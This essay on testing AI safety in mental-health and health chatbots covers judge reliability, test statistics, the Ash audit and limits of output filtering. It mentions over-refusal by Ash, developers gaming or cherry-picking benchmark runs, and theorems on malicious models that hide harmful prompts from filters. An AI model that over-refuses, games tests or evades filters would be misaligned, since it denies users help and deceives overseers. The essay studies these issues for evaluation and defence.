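In the study by Bentley and colleagues, three clinicians rated each of the 90 conversations on all five dimensions of VERA-MH. That gave 1,350 pairs of ratings to compare, and the clinicians disagreed in 229 of them, or 17%. Some agreement would occur by chance even if they had rated at random, so the study uses a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

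α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Given how often the clinicians used each of the four ratings, chance alone would produce disagreement in about 72% of pairs. Alpha is therefore about 1 − 0.17 / 0.72, or 0.76. The published figure, calculated from exact counts, is 0.77. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers often treat 0.70 as the minimum for reliable ratings.

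In the most common kind of disagreement, 63 of the 229, one clinician saw best practice and another saw a high potential for harm.

The judge model, GPT-4o, reached an alpha of 0.81 against the clinicians' majority view. This doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than the clinicians, because a majority view reduces the effect of individual errors, so any rater will tend to agree with it more than with a single colleague. When the team counted the judge as one more rater alongside the clinicians, alpha was 0.76. This is still a good result, since the judge was about as consistent with the clinicians as they were with one another.

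Judge models are less good at finding the worst replies. The four tested caught between 77% and 85% of the ratings that clinicians considered highly harmful. Each was very consistent when it scored the same conversations five times, with alphas of 0.92 to 0.98. But because a judge tends to repeat its mistakes, running it again won't reveal them.

Judges also raise false alarms. GPT-4o chose the harmful rating in about 6% of comparisons where a clinician had chosen one of the two milder ratings. Suppose a better assistant deserves the harmful rating only 1% of the time, and its judge catches 80% of those cases and wrongly flags 6% of the rest:

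0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.06 ≈ 6.7%

Only about one flag in eight is correct. If the developer then halves the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate falls only from 6.7% to 6.4%, so the improvement is hard to see. As assistants improve, a growing share of the judge's flags are errors, so people have to read more of what it flags.

Published agreement rates are hard to compare. Vowels and colleagues report that their judge matched the clinicians' consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians matched each other on 89.4%. Neither figure is corrected for chance. The judge matched the consensus every time on clinical judgement, but nearly every chatbot did well on that measure, so a judge that always gave full marks would have come close. Agreement was 87.0% on how well the chatbot explored the risk, the measure on which chatbots differed most.

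In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a benchmark from MIT and other universities, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues report that most experts agreed with the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. Agreement was 0.667 after correction for chance.

Other language-model judges did worse in the experiments for *CounselBench* (2025). They systematically overrated answers to mental-health questions and overlooked safety problems that human experts had identified. This may have been because of their instructions or because the task was different, but a developer can't assume that a judge validated on one rubric will work with another.

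A model used as a judge may also favor models from its own family. GPT-4o agreed with the clinicians most closely when it rated conversations with GPT-4o, but the other judges showed a similar pattern, so those conversations may have been easier to rate. Bentley and colleagues recommend against using a single model to evaluate itself or others in its family. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) instead uses a panel of three judges from different companies to score 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations.

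### How much a clean result proves

Suppose an assistant gets through 300 test conversations without a serious failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the chance of this happening is

(1 − p)^300

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So if the true rate were above 1%, a clean result would be unlikely, and the developer can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. For any large number of conversations *n*, the upper limit is close to 3/*n*, a result that statisticians call the rule of three. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.)

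The table applies the rule to the 1.5 million people at risk each week in the earlier illustration, assuming one conversation per person.

| Conversations without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | People affected per week at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,500 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 150 |

The recommended VERA-MH test has 200 conversations, 180 of them with users at risk. If an assistant handled all 180 correctly, its failure rate with such users could still be as high as about 1.7%. Only the other 20 conversations test for needless alarm, and an assistant that handled all of them correctly might still mishandle up to 14% of users who are not at risk.

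Larger tests are affordable. Belli and colleagues put the cost of a full evaluation at around $220, so 30,000 conversations would cost about $33,000. Making those conversations independent is harder. With only 100 profiles, each simulated user would appear 300 times, and the test would still cover only 100 kinds of person.

*Beyond Simulations*, a study by Slingshot AI, the company that makes the mental-health chatbot Ash, tested GPT-5 on 20 plainly unsafe requests about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders, running each one 100 times. GPT-5 replied safely all 2,000 times. By the rule of three, this puts an upper limit of 0.15% on its failure rate, but only for those 20 requests. If GPT-5 reliably failed on one in ten requests of this kind, there would still be a 12% chance that a set of 20 included none of them (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). Repeating a request shows how much the replies vary, but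 developers need new requests to find out what else might go wrong.

The judge's errors also weaken the evidence from a test with no flags. If the judge misses a fifth of serious failures, finding no flags in 300 conversations rules out only serious failure rates above 1.25%.

### What 20,000 real conversations add

*Beyond Simulations* mainly compares published tests with real use. Slingshot's researchers ran four published test sets on Ash and on several OpenAI models, then examined 20,000 real conversations from Ash users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, which benefits if Ash looks safe.

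The audit compared Ash's own safety classifier, which triggers a crisis banner, with a judge model that checked each conversation four times for signs of suicide or self-harm. When the judge model detected signs that the classifier had missed, two psychologists read the conversation, and a third settled any disagreement.

| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
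| Judge readings needed to count as flagged | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Left for the psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving risk | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 |

The classifier had therefore missed 80 conversations that involved risk. In 77 of them, Ash's conversational model had given crisis resources anyway. The other three involved self-harm but not suicidal thoughts.

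Slingshot reports 3 failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%, but most of those conversations had nothing to do with self-harm, so there was no risk to miss. It also gives a rate of 0.38%, which is 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged. The psychologists found no risk in 264 of the 800, which leaves 536 if the 456 caught by both detectors were all genuine. Out of those 536, the failure rate is 0.56%, and the classifier alone missed 15%. Three failures in 536 are also consistent with a true rate as high as 1.4%.

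All these figures could be too low. Nobody read the roughly 19,200 conversations that the judge hadn't flagged often enough for review, and Slingshot acknowledges that its estimate is a lower bound. The December batch also had a stricter rule for flagging, so its clean result may partly reflect a less thorough search. Reading a random sample of the unread conversations would help estimate how many risks were missed. If a sample of 300 contained no missed risk, as many as 192 of the 19,200 still could. If a sample of 3,000 contained none, that number would fall to about 19.

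Slingshot concludes that failure rates were far higher on test sets than in real use. The data support this only weakly, because the two parts of the study measured different things. The tests ran on the conversational model alone and looked for harmful or direct answers. The audit covered the whole product, including the banner, and looked for missing crisis resources. A reply containing something harmful could therefore pass the audit if a banner appeared.

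One of the test results also overstates the value of refusal. On 30 questions about suicide, Ash answered directly 11% of the time, compared with 54% to 68% for the OpenAI models, and the study presents the lower figure as a sign of safety. But clinicians had rated four of those questions as very low risk, and Ash answered these directly only 5% of the time, while the OpenAI models always did. A mental-health chatbot may have good reason to ask why someone wants to know, but counting every direct answer as a failure hides over-refusal. The audit did not measure false positives either.

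The real conversations included cases that a test writer would probably not invent. One user set up a private code for their feelings and later used only the code. The classifier, which looked for explicit signs, missed those messages, but the conversational model still recognized the code and gave crisis resources. In one of the three failures, the only sign was an ambiguous abbreviation in the last message. Real users also return after days or weeks, but VERA-MH starts every conversation afresh, so it can't test whether an assistant would connect two visits.

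### Scores that reward a hotline number

The audit counted the other two conversations as failures because no crisis resources appeared, but Ash had done something useful in both. In one, the user agreed to contact another person, though Ash gave no specific number. In the other, Ash helped the user calm down without mentioning a crisis line, and the user later left a grateful comment saying the urge to self-harm had passed. The comment doesn't prove that the reply was safe, but a clinician might have rated both conversations well.

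The 77 successes have the same limitation, because the audit recorded that Ash gave crisis resources but did not grade the rest of the reply. According to the study, judging safety only by whether a reply contains hotline text can be misleading.

If a reply earns most of its marks for including a hotline number, developers will train assistants to give one every time. Separate scores, such as the five ratings in VERA-MH, reduce this incentive. But if someone averages them, a hotline number can still make up for an otherwise harmful reply. It is safer to set a minimum for each rating and fail any reply that falls below one.

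To check whether a scoring system passes harmful replies because they include a helpline, a developer can take 100 replies that clinicians consider harmful, add a helpline to the end of each, and score them again. Some scores for support may reasonably rise, but if any of the harmful replies now passes, the scoring system needs to change.

A related limitation of VERA-MH is that it scores only the model's text and does not count banners, pop-ups or referrals to human reviewers. An assistant that asks a careful question while the app displays the helpline number would lose marks for not repeating it. This gives developers who want a high score a reason to put the number in the text as well, whether or not the user needs to see it twice.

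Overall scores can also hide a chatbot's failure to ask questions. In Vowels and colleagues' benchmark, 125 combinations of model and settings scored between 81 and 99 out of 100 overall, and the top combinations were 0.01 points apart. Scores for exploring the risk, for instance by asking about a plan or sources of support, ranged from 22 to 93. VERA-MH's tests of older models showed the same weakness. Its GPT-4o judge gave half of the 90 conversations the most serious rating because the chatbot had not properly asked whether the user was suicidal or unsafe. An assistant that offers sympathy and a phone number still has to ask, because it needs the answer to know how urgent the danger is.

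### Repeating the tests after a change

A test score applies to one version of an assistant, so the developer has to rerun the tests whenever the model, the system prompt, a filter or a threshold changes. OpenAI's addendum to the GPT-5 system card, which reported the 65% to 80% fall in poor replies mentioned earlier, compares the default ChatGPT model of August 15, 2025, with the one that replaced it on October 3. This comparison is much more informative than a single score for the new model.

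An 80% reduction in replies that fall short leaves a failure rate of 2% if the starting rate was 10%, and 0.2% if it was 1%. Lower rates require larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 4,700 independent conversations with each version. With only 200 per version, the developer would usually find one or two failures each time and couldn't tell whether the rate had fallen.

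Using the same profiles for both versions removes some of the random variation. The simulated user and the judge must also stay the same, or the developer can't tell whether the assistant changed or the test did. Most of these tools run on commercial models that their makers can alter without notice. Vowels and colleagues use one fixed version of GPT-4o for both roles. When the maker withdraws such a model, the developer can have the old and new judges score the same stored conversations and measure how much their scores differ.

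Incidents reveal cases that nobody thought to test. After a user complaint, a reviewer's report or a near miss, the developer can write a new conversation with the same pattern but none of the person's details, and confirm that the current version fails it. The developer should write several variations, because an assistant may learn to handle the exact wording and little else, and keep some of them out of training to check whether the fix carries over to similar conversations. For the abbreviation that Ash missed, for example, the developer should test other abbreviations, as well as conversations in which the same letters mean something innocent.

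Testing in production depends on incidents reaching the developer. A person who gets a bad reply may close the app without reporting it, and a filter that missed the danger leaves no record of it. The developer therefore needs to give users and families an easy way to report problems, and to check a random sample of conversations that no system has flagged.

### Who runs the test

OpenAI's measurements are valuable because it knows its products best and can see conversations that outsiders can't. But it benefits from reporting a large improvement, and in the GPT-5 comparison it defined the desired behavior, chose the experts, ran the tests and published the result. Spring Health is in a similar position with VERA-MH, since its employees wrote the rubric and supplied the six clinicians who validated it.

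Publishing the test only partly helps. Belli and colleagues warn that a company could train its model for the test or choose which results to report unless someone independent checks the version and settings. Choosing which results to report can have a large effect even when it looks honest. An assistant that fails in 1% of conversations has a 13% chance of completing 200 without a failure. If its developer runs the test five times and publishes only the best run, the chance of a perfect score rises to 51%.

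Open tests are also easier to train for. VERA-MH generates new conversations each time, but its 100 profiles are public and stay the same. Vowels and colleagues keep their prompts, scoring examples and transcripts private for this reason, which makes cheating harder but prevents outsiders from checking the work. Two of the researchers list their affiliation for the study as the company Kivira Health, and one has since moved to OpenAI.

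Outside evaluators such as Transluce can avoid some of these conflicts, even if they depend on the companies for access. Transluce published its transcripts, rubrics and user profiles, so readers can check its scores. A developer testing its own product can also make its results easier to check by naming the exact version, reporting every run, and letting outside clinicians score a random sample of conversations before seeing the company's results.

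## What output filtering cannot do, in theory and in measurement

A test can show how often an output filter fails, but not whether a better filter would have succeeded. Better training cannot fix some failures, because the reply may not contain the fact that makes it harmful, or because recognizing the harm may take more computation than the filter has available.

### Identical replies in different situations

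Suppose an assistant writes the same short, affectionate farewell letter for 10,000 people, of whom 9,980 are emigrating, retiring or in hospice care and 20 are planning suicide. A filter that checks only the letter can't tell these people apart. It can pass every letter and miss the 20 people in crisis, or block every letter and wrongly refuse the other 9,980. Blocking half the letters at random would still miss about 10 people in crisis and wrongly refuse about 4,990 others.

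The same reasoning gives a minimum error for any filter that sees only the text. For each text *t*, let P(t, harmful) be the share of all replies that consist of *t* and are harmful in their situation, and let P(t, harmless) be the share that consist of *t* and are harmless. Whichever verdict the filter gives on *t*, it is wrong about one of these shares, so the best it can do is to be wrong about the smaller one. Adding up over all texts gives

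minimum error = Σ min[P(t, harmful), P(t, harmless)]

For the letter, the two shares are 0.002 and 0.998, so the minimum error rate is 0.2%, or 20 errors in 10,000. More training data or a larger model can't reduce it, and moving the threshold only changes which group the errors affect. A text that is harmful in every situation adds nothing to the sum, which is why filters can do well on explicit instructions for self-harm.

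The formula gives both kinds of error equal weight, and by that measure the best policy is to pass every letter. Most people would give more weight to a missed crisis. If one missed person counts as much as *c* wrongly withheld letters, the weighted error is 20*c* for passing everything and 9,980 for blocking everything, so blocking is better once *c* exceeds 499.

The formula also applies when a filter has no record of the airline's phone numbers and so can't tell a true number from a false one. Suppose 10,000 replies are identical except for the support number they give, and 100 of the numbers are false. The minimum for this filter is 100 errors. The developer can supply the missing fact by giving the filter a list of the airline's real numbers, but no list can show who is going to use a farewell letter.

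### What the missing information is worth

Extra information lets a filter divide identical replies into groups and judge each group separately. It can't raise the lowest error the filter can achieve, because the filter could always ignore the information. It lowers that error only if it changes the best verdict for at least one group.

Suppose the filter also reads the earlier conversation and finds signs of despair in 300 of the 10,000 cases, including 16 of the 20 people in crisis. The signs are informative, since 5.3% of this group is in crisis compared with 0.2% overall. But if both kinds of error count equally, the filter still makes the fewest errors by passing the letter in both groups. It then misses 16 people in crisis in the group with signs of despair and 4 in the other, so the minimum stays at 20 errors.

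The benefit appears when a missed crisis counts for more. The table assumes that missing one person is as bad as wrongly withholding 100 letters. In its last row, the assistant has asked those 300 people directly whether they are thinking about suicide. Fourteen of the 16 people in crisis say yes, and so do 5 of the other 284, perhaps because they misunderstood. (All these numbers are invented.)

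| What the filter knows | Best policy | People missed | Letters wrongly withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The letter | Pass everything | 20 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The letter and any signs of despair | Withhold the 300 | 4 | 284 | 684 |
| The letter, the signs and the answers | Withhold the 19 who said yes | 6 | 5 | 605 |

Asking the question also reduces the plain count of errors, from 20 to 11. An output filter can't ask questions, so the answer is available only if the assistant asks.

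A provenance check supplies the missing fact about the phone number. If it identifies 95 of the 100 false numbers and confirms all the genuine ones, the minimum number of errors falls from 100 to 5.

These figures describe the best possible filter at each level of information. An actual filter can get worse when it has more to read, as She and colleagues found when they added Wikipedia paragraphs to its input.

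### The same advice for different people

Advice to fast for a day is usually harmless for a healthy adult but may be dangerous for somebody with an ulcer. In *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) measured how often such differences change a safety rating in real conversations. They collected donated chat histories from 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the replies from 1 to 7, and the researchers counted a conversation as high-risk if its lowest rating was 3 or less.

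In 5,657 of these conversations, the user had already revealed something relevant in an earlier chat, such as a chronic illness. The judge rated these again with a summary of what the user had revealed. Depending on the country, 25.2% to 26.3% of the conversations first rated low-risk were now rated high-risk, while only 5.6% to 9.9% of those first rated high-risk were now rated low-risk. Ratings changed the most for fitness advice, where 27.6% to 38.0% of conversations were rated high-risk without the user's history and 54.8% to 68.0% with it.

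These percentages show how often one judge changed its own verdict, not the minimum error from the formula. A better filter might have guessed some of the risks without the history. The judge is also a language model that may rate advice as more dangerous whenever it receives a list of someone's illnesses, and nobody knows how many of these users came to harm.

An earlier experiment gives some evidence against that last explanation. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) designed the rating scale that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella later used. They had a judge model rate health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with and without giving the judge a profile of the user. With the profile, the rating of the same reply fell from about 5 to about 3 for highly vulnerable users, but stayed at about 5 or rose towards 6 for users with low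 vulnerability. The judge therefore did not mark replies down merely because it had a profile.

Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could solve the problem by describing themselves. The researchers added as many as five facts about the user to each prompt, choosing either those that users said they would probably mention or those that professionals considered most relevant to safety. Neither set of facts fully closed the gap between the ratings with and without the user's profile.

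### Harm that takes work to recognize

Unlimited computing power wouldn't help a filter that lacks the user's history. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study the opposite case, in which the text contains the necessary information but the filter doesn't have enough computing power to extract it.

Their theorems rest on three standard assumptions in cryptography:

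- *Time-lock puzzles exist.* Such a puzzle is quick to create but takes a set number of steps to solve, and extra processors don't make the solution much faster.
- *One-way functions exist.* These are easy to compute and very hard to reverse.
- *Public-key encryption is secure.* Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching private key can read it.

Cryptographers widely believe all three, though nobody has proved them. Ball and colleagues use a time-lock puzzle that a large enough quantum computer could break, but they point to newer designs that might withstand one.

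The main theorem on prompts states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there are a model and a source of harmful prompts such that the harmful prompts make the model misbehave, but no efficient filter can reliably distinguish them from the innocent ones. The theorem on replies states that for any model, there are a second model and a measure of harm such that the second model's replies are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's replies.

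| What the filter reads | Assumption | Filters that the theorem rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Time-lock puzzles | Those that run much faster than the model |
| Prompts, when the attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions | All that run in polynomial time |
| Prompts, when the model has a published key | Public-key encryption | All that run in polynomial time |
| Replies | Time-lock puzzles | All that run in polynomial time, even if they run longer than the model |

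"Efficient" therefore has two meanings. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which covers practically any filter that a company could run. The first theorem rules out a narrower set: filters that take far fewer than t^ε steps, where *t* is the number of steps the model takes for each token and ε is a constant between 0 and 1. If ε were 0.5 and the model took a million steps per token, the theorem would cover filters that take far fewer than 1,000 steps.

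All four theorems rely on the idea that uncovering a text's meaning can take a certain amount of work. If the model can do that work and the filter can't, the filter can't tell the prompt from an ordinary one. The harm in a reply may become clear only to the person who uses the reply, or only after the consequences have occurred. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that certain kinds of client be excluded. A fifth theorem extends the argument to filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them.

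Ball and colleagues conclude that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", which means a developer can't make a powerful, untrustworthy model safe by adding a weaker external filter. The version they published the following year, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), goes further, concluding that filtering requires access to the model's internal workings and about as much computing power as the model itself.

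That second conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. They show that certain filters fail in the worst case, not that a filter with equal resources would succeed. The theorem on replies even applies to filters that run longer than the model, so equal computing power would not be enough there. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that a filter as powerful as the model would also have to be made trustworthy, which only moves the problem from the model to the filter.

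The main theorem proves that for every honest model there exists a malicious replacement, which it shows how to construct, on which the filter fails. It does not show that any model now in use is open to the same attack. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the constructed model is contrived, but argue that an outside auditor can't see inside a model and therefore needs a filter that works on all of them. This is a good argument for auditors, but it is weaker for a developer who trained the model and has no reason to think that it conceals harmful instructions.

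These theorems don't apply to the farewell letter or the false phone number. Both are easy to read, but the filter lacks a fact about the world that it needs to judge them. The theorems don't apply to explicit self-harm instructions either, since Ball and colleagues note that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognize. They matter more for models that write plans too complex for anyone to check quickly.

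### Rules that a filter can enforce exactly

A perfect filter would block every forbidden text and pass every permitted one. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, if a model can produce any finite text, such a filter exists if and only if the content policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine whether a text breaks it. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on computer programs that would ever perform a harmful action is not. For an undecidable policy, every filter misjudges infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks everything forbidden also blocks infinitely many permitted texts.

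This is less serious than it sounds, because real replies have a maximum length, and for any maximum a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no practical way to find it. The infinitely many mistakes may also involve texts that the model almost never writes. Amer and colleagues prove that, for any given pattern of use and any error rate above zero, some filter blocks every forbidden text and wrongly blocks permitted ones no more often than that rate.

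That result is consistent with the minimum of 20 errors for the farewell letters. The proof treats each text as either forbidden or permitted, whoever receives it, while the minimum for the letters arises because the same text is harmful for one person and harmless for another. In ordinary use, then, missing information, not undecidability, guarantees a minimum average error rate.

Amer and colleagues also show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a list of forbidden actions if it sees each of a program's actions in advance and can stop it. A developer can therefore guarantee that a shopping agent pays only the shops on an approved list, though how well this protects users depends on which shops are listed. The developer can't guarantee in the same way that the agent never falls for a scam.

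### Whether more filtering reaches zero

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, measured what happens as a filter works harder. Their simplest filter requests up to 64 replies to the same prompt, gives each a risk score based on keywords, and returns the one with the lowest score. They tested it on prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, many of them about cybersecurity. The table gives the share of returned replies that were harmful:

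| Model | 1 reply requested | Up to 16 | Up to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3B) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70B) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120B) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Two other filter designs did slightly worse. Dutt and colleagues conclude that the harmful share falls at first, then levels off above zero at what they call a harm floor.

Extra replies bring diminishing returns. For the largest model, the first 15 extra replies cut the harm rate by 12 percentage points, and the next 48 cut it by only 3. But all nine combinations of model and filter still did better with 64 replies than with 16. The largest model's rate halved when the number of replies rose from 1 to 16. If it kept halving with every sixteenfold increase, it would be 8.5% at 64 replies, very close to the measured 9%, and would eventually approach zero. The same calculation predicts about 23% and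 14% for the smaller models, but their measured rates were 26% and 15%, so their improvement slowed more.

The experiment's design could also produce a floor on the failure rate. The filter had to return one of the model's replies, so it failed whenever all of them were harmful. A filter that could send a fixed refusal instead would avoid that failure, though it would also refuse some harmless requests. The experiment also used keywords to decide which replies were harmful, so a harmless reply with enough technical terms could count as a failure that no amount of filtering would remove.

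The theory gives only limited support for a floor. One part observes that training usually makes harmful replies less likely without making them impossible. This is plausible, but a remaining chance of one in a trillion would satisfy it. A second part relies on one-way functions and a specially constructed kind of harm, much like the theorems of Ball and colleagues. The third gives a lower bound for filters that learn about harm through a limited number of queries:

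remaining harm ≥ constant × d / m

Here *d* measures how complex the set of harmful replies is, and *m* is the number of queries. Quadrupling the queries cuts this bound to a quarter, so it approaches zero as filtering increases. The theory therefore predicts some remaining harm for any fixed amount of filtering. The experiment agrees with that prediction, but a test of almost any imperfect filter would too. Dutt and colleagues describe their floors as evidence of persistent risk in the settings they tested, not as definitive limits.

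### Judgment outside the model or inside it

None of these results gives a failure rate for ordinary use, and a filter that misses some harm can still prevent a lot of it. In the published version of their study, Ball and colleagues sent 1,097 attack prompts through Llama Guard 2, a classifier Meta released in 2024, and it stopped about 66% of them. The same classifier then checked the replies to the rest. Together, the two checks stopped 77% to 80% of the attacks, depending on the model. Google's ShieldGemma stopped only 29% to 34%.

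Ball and colleagues present these figures as evidence that current filters are inadequate. A developer who would otherwise have no filter could reasonably see Llama Guard's result as a large benefit. Both readings are limited because the prompts were attacks rather than ordinary requests, some of the replies that passed may have been harmless, and the test did not measure how many harmless prompts the filters would have blocked.

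A filter's benefit in a real product also depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the model. Suppose a model mishandles 1% of risky conversations. A filter that catches 77% of those failures reduces the rate to 0.23%. But if the model usually fails because the user only hinted at the danger, the filter may miss the same hints. If it catches only 20% of the failures, the rate falls to 0.8%. Developers should therefore measure the filter on the model's own failures, because it may score much higher on a standard test.

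The alternative is to rely on the model's own judgment. The model normally reads the whole conversation and uses most of the computing power. It can ask a question when unsure and give a safe completion where a filter might only block. The arithmetic of the farewell letters and the conclusion of Ball and colleagues both support this approach.

However, a model can have the information it needs and still respond badly. In the high-risk conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella examined, the user had usually disclosed the fact that made the advice dangerous, such as an ulcer, an operation or suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT adapted its tone and content to the user but did not add the necessary warning or referral. Some of these disclosures came from earlier conversations, which the model may not have had access to. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found that 56 lacked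 a needed referral and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice.

Newer models did not reliably do better. The share of high-risk health conversations rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, and fell with GPT-5.2 only in India and Nigeria. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for country and type of question, though users may still have brought harder problems over time. Transluce found large improvements in how newer models handle mental-health crises, but that progress may not extend to ordinary health advice.

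A separate filter is useful because it can catch mistakes in the model's judgment. Its task is much narrower than the model's, and a developer can often change it without retraining the assistant. Marinov and Fitzgerald object that a powerful filter needs supervision too. This objection is most serious when a model is concealing harm and less serious for ordinary mistakes, where even a fallible second check helps if it fails in different cases from the model.

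Ball and colleagues argue that spending on safety should match or exceed spending on capability. The theorems don't support any particular figure for ordinary use, and money spent on computing power would often be better spent on something else. A filter ten times larger would do no better on the identical letters, but one that could read the earlier messages would find most of the people in crisis.

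Since some errors will remain, Amer and colleagues recommend that rules about meaning or effect specify a tolerated error rate. Each rule should also name the kinds of use and attacker it covers and who reviews the mistakes. A promise that the assistant will never write a farewell letter for someone in crisis fails this standard because it allows no errors, and even with the conversation history and the answers to a direct question, the best policy in the example above misses 6 people out of 20. The developer can instead state how many misses it considers acceptable, count them in a reviewed sample of conversations, and name the person who must act when the number is higher.
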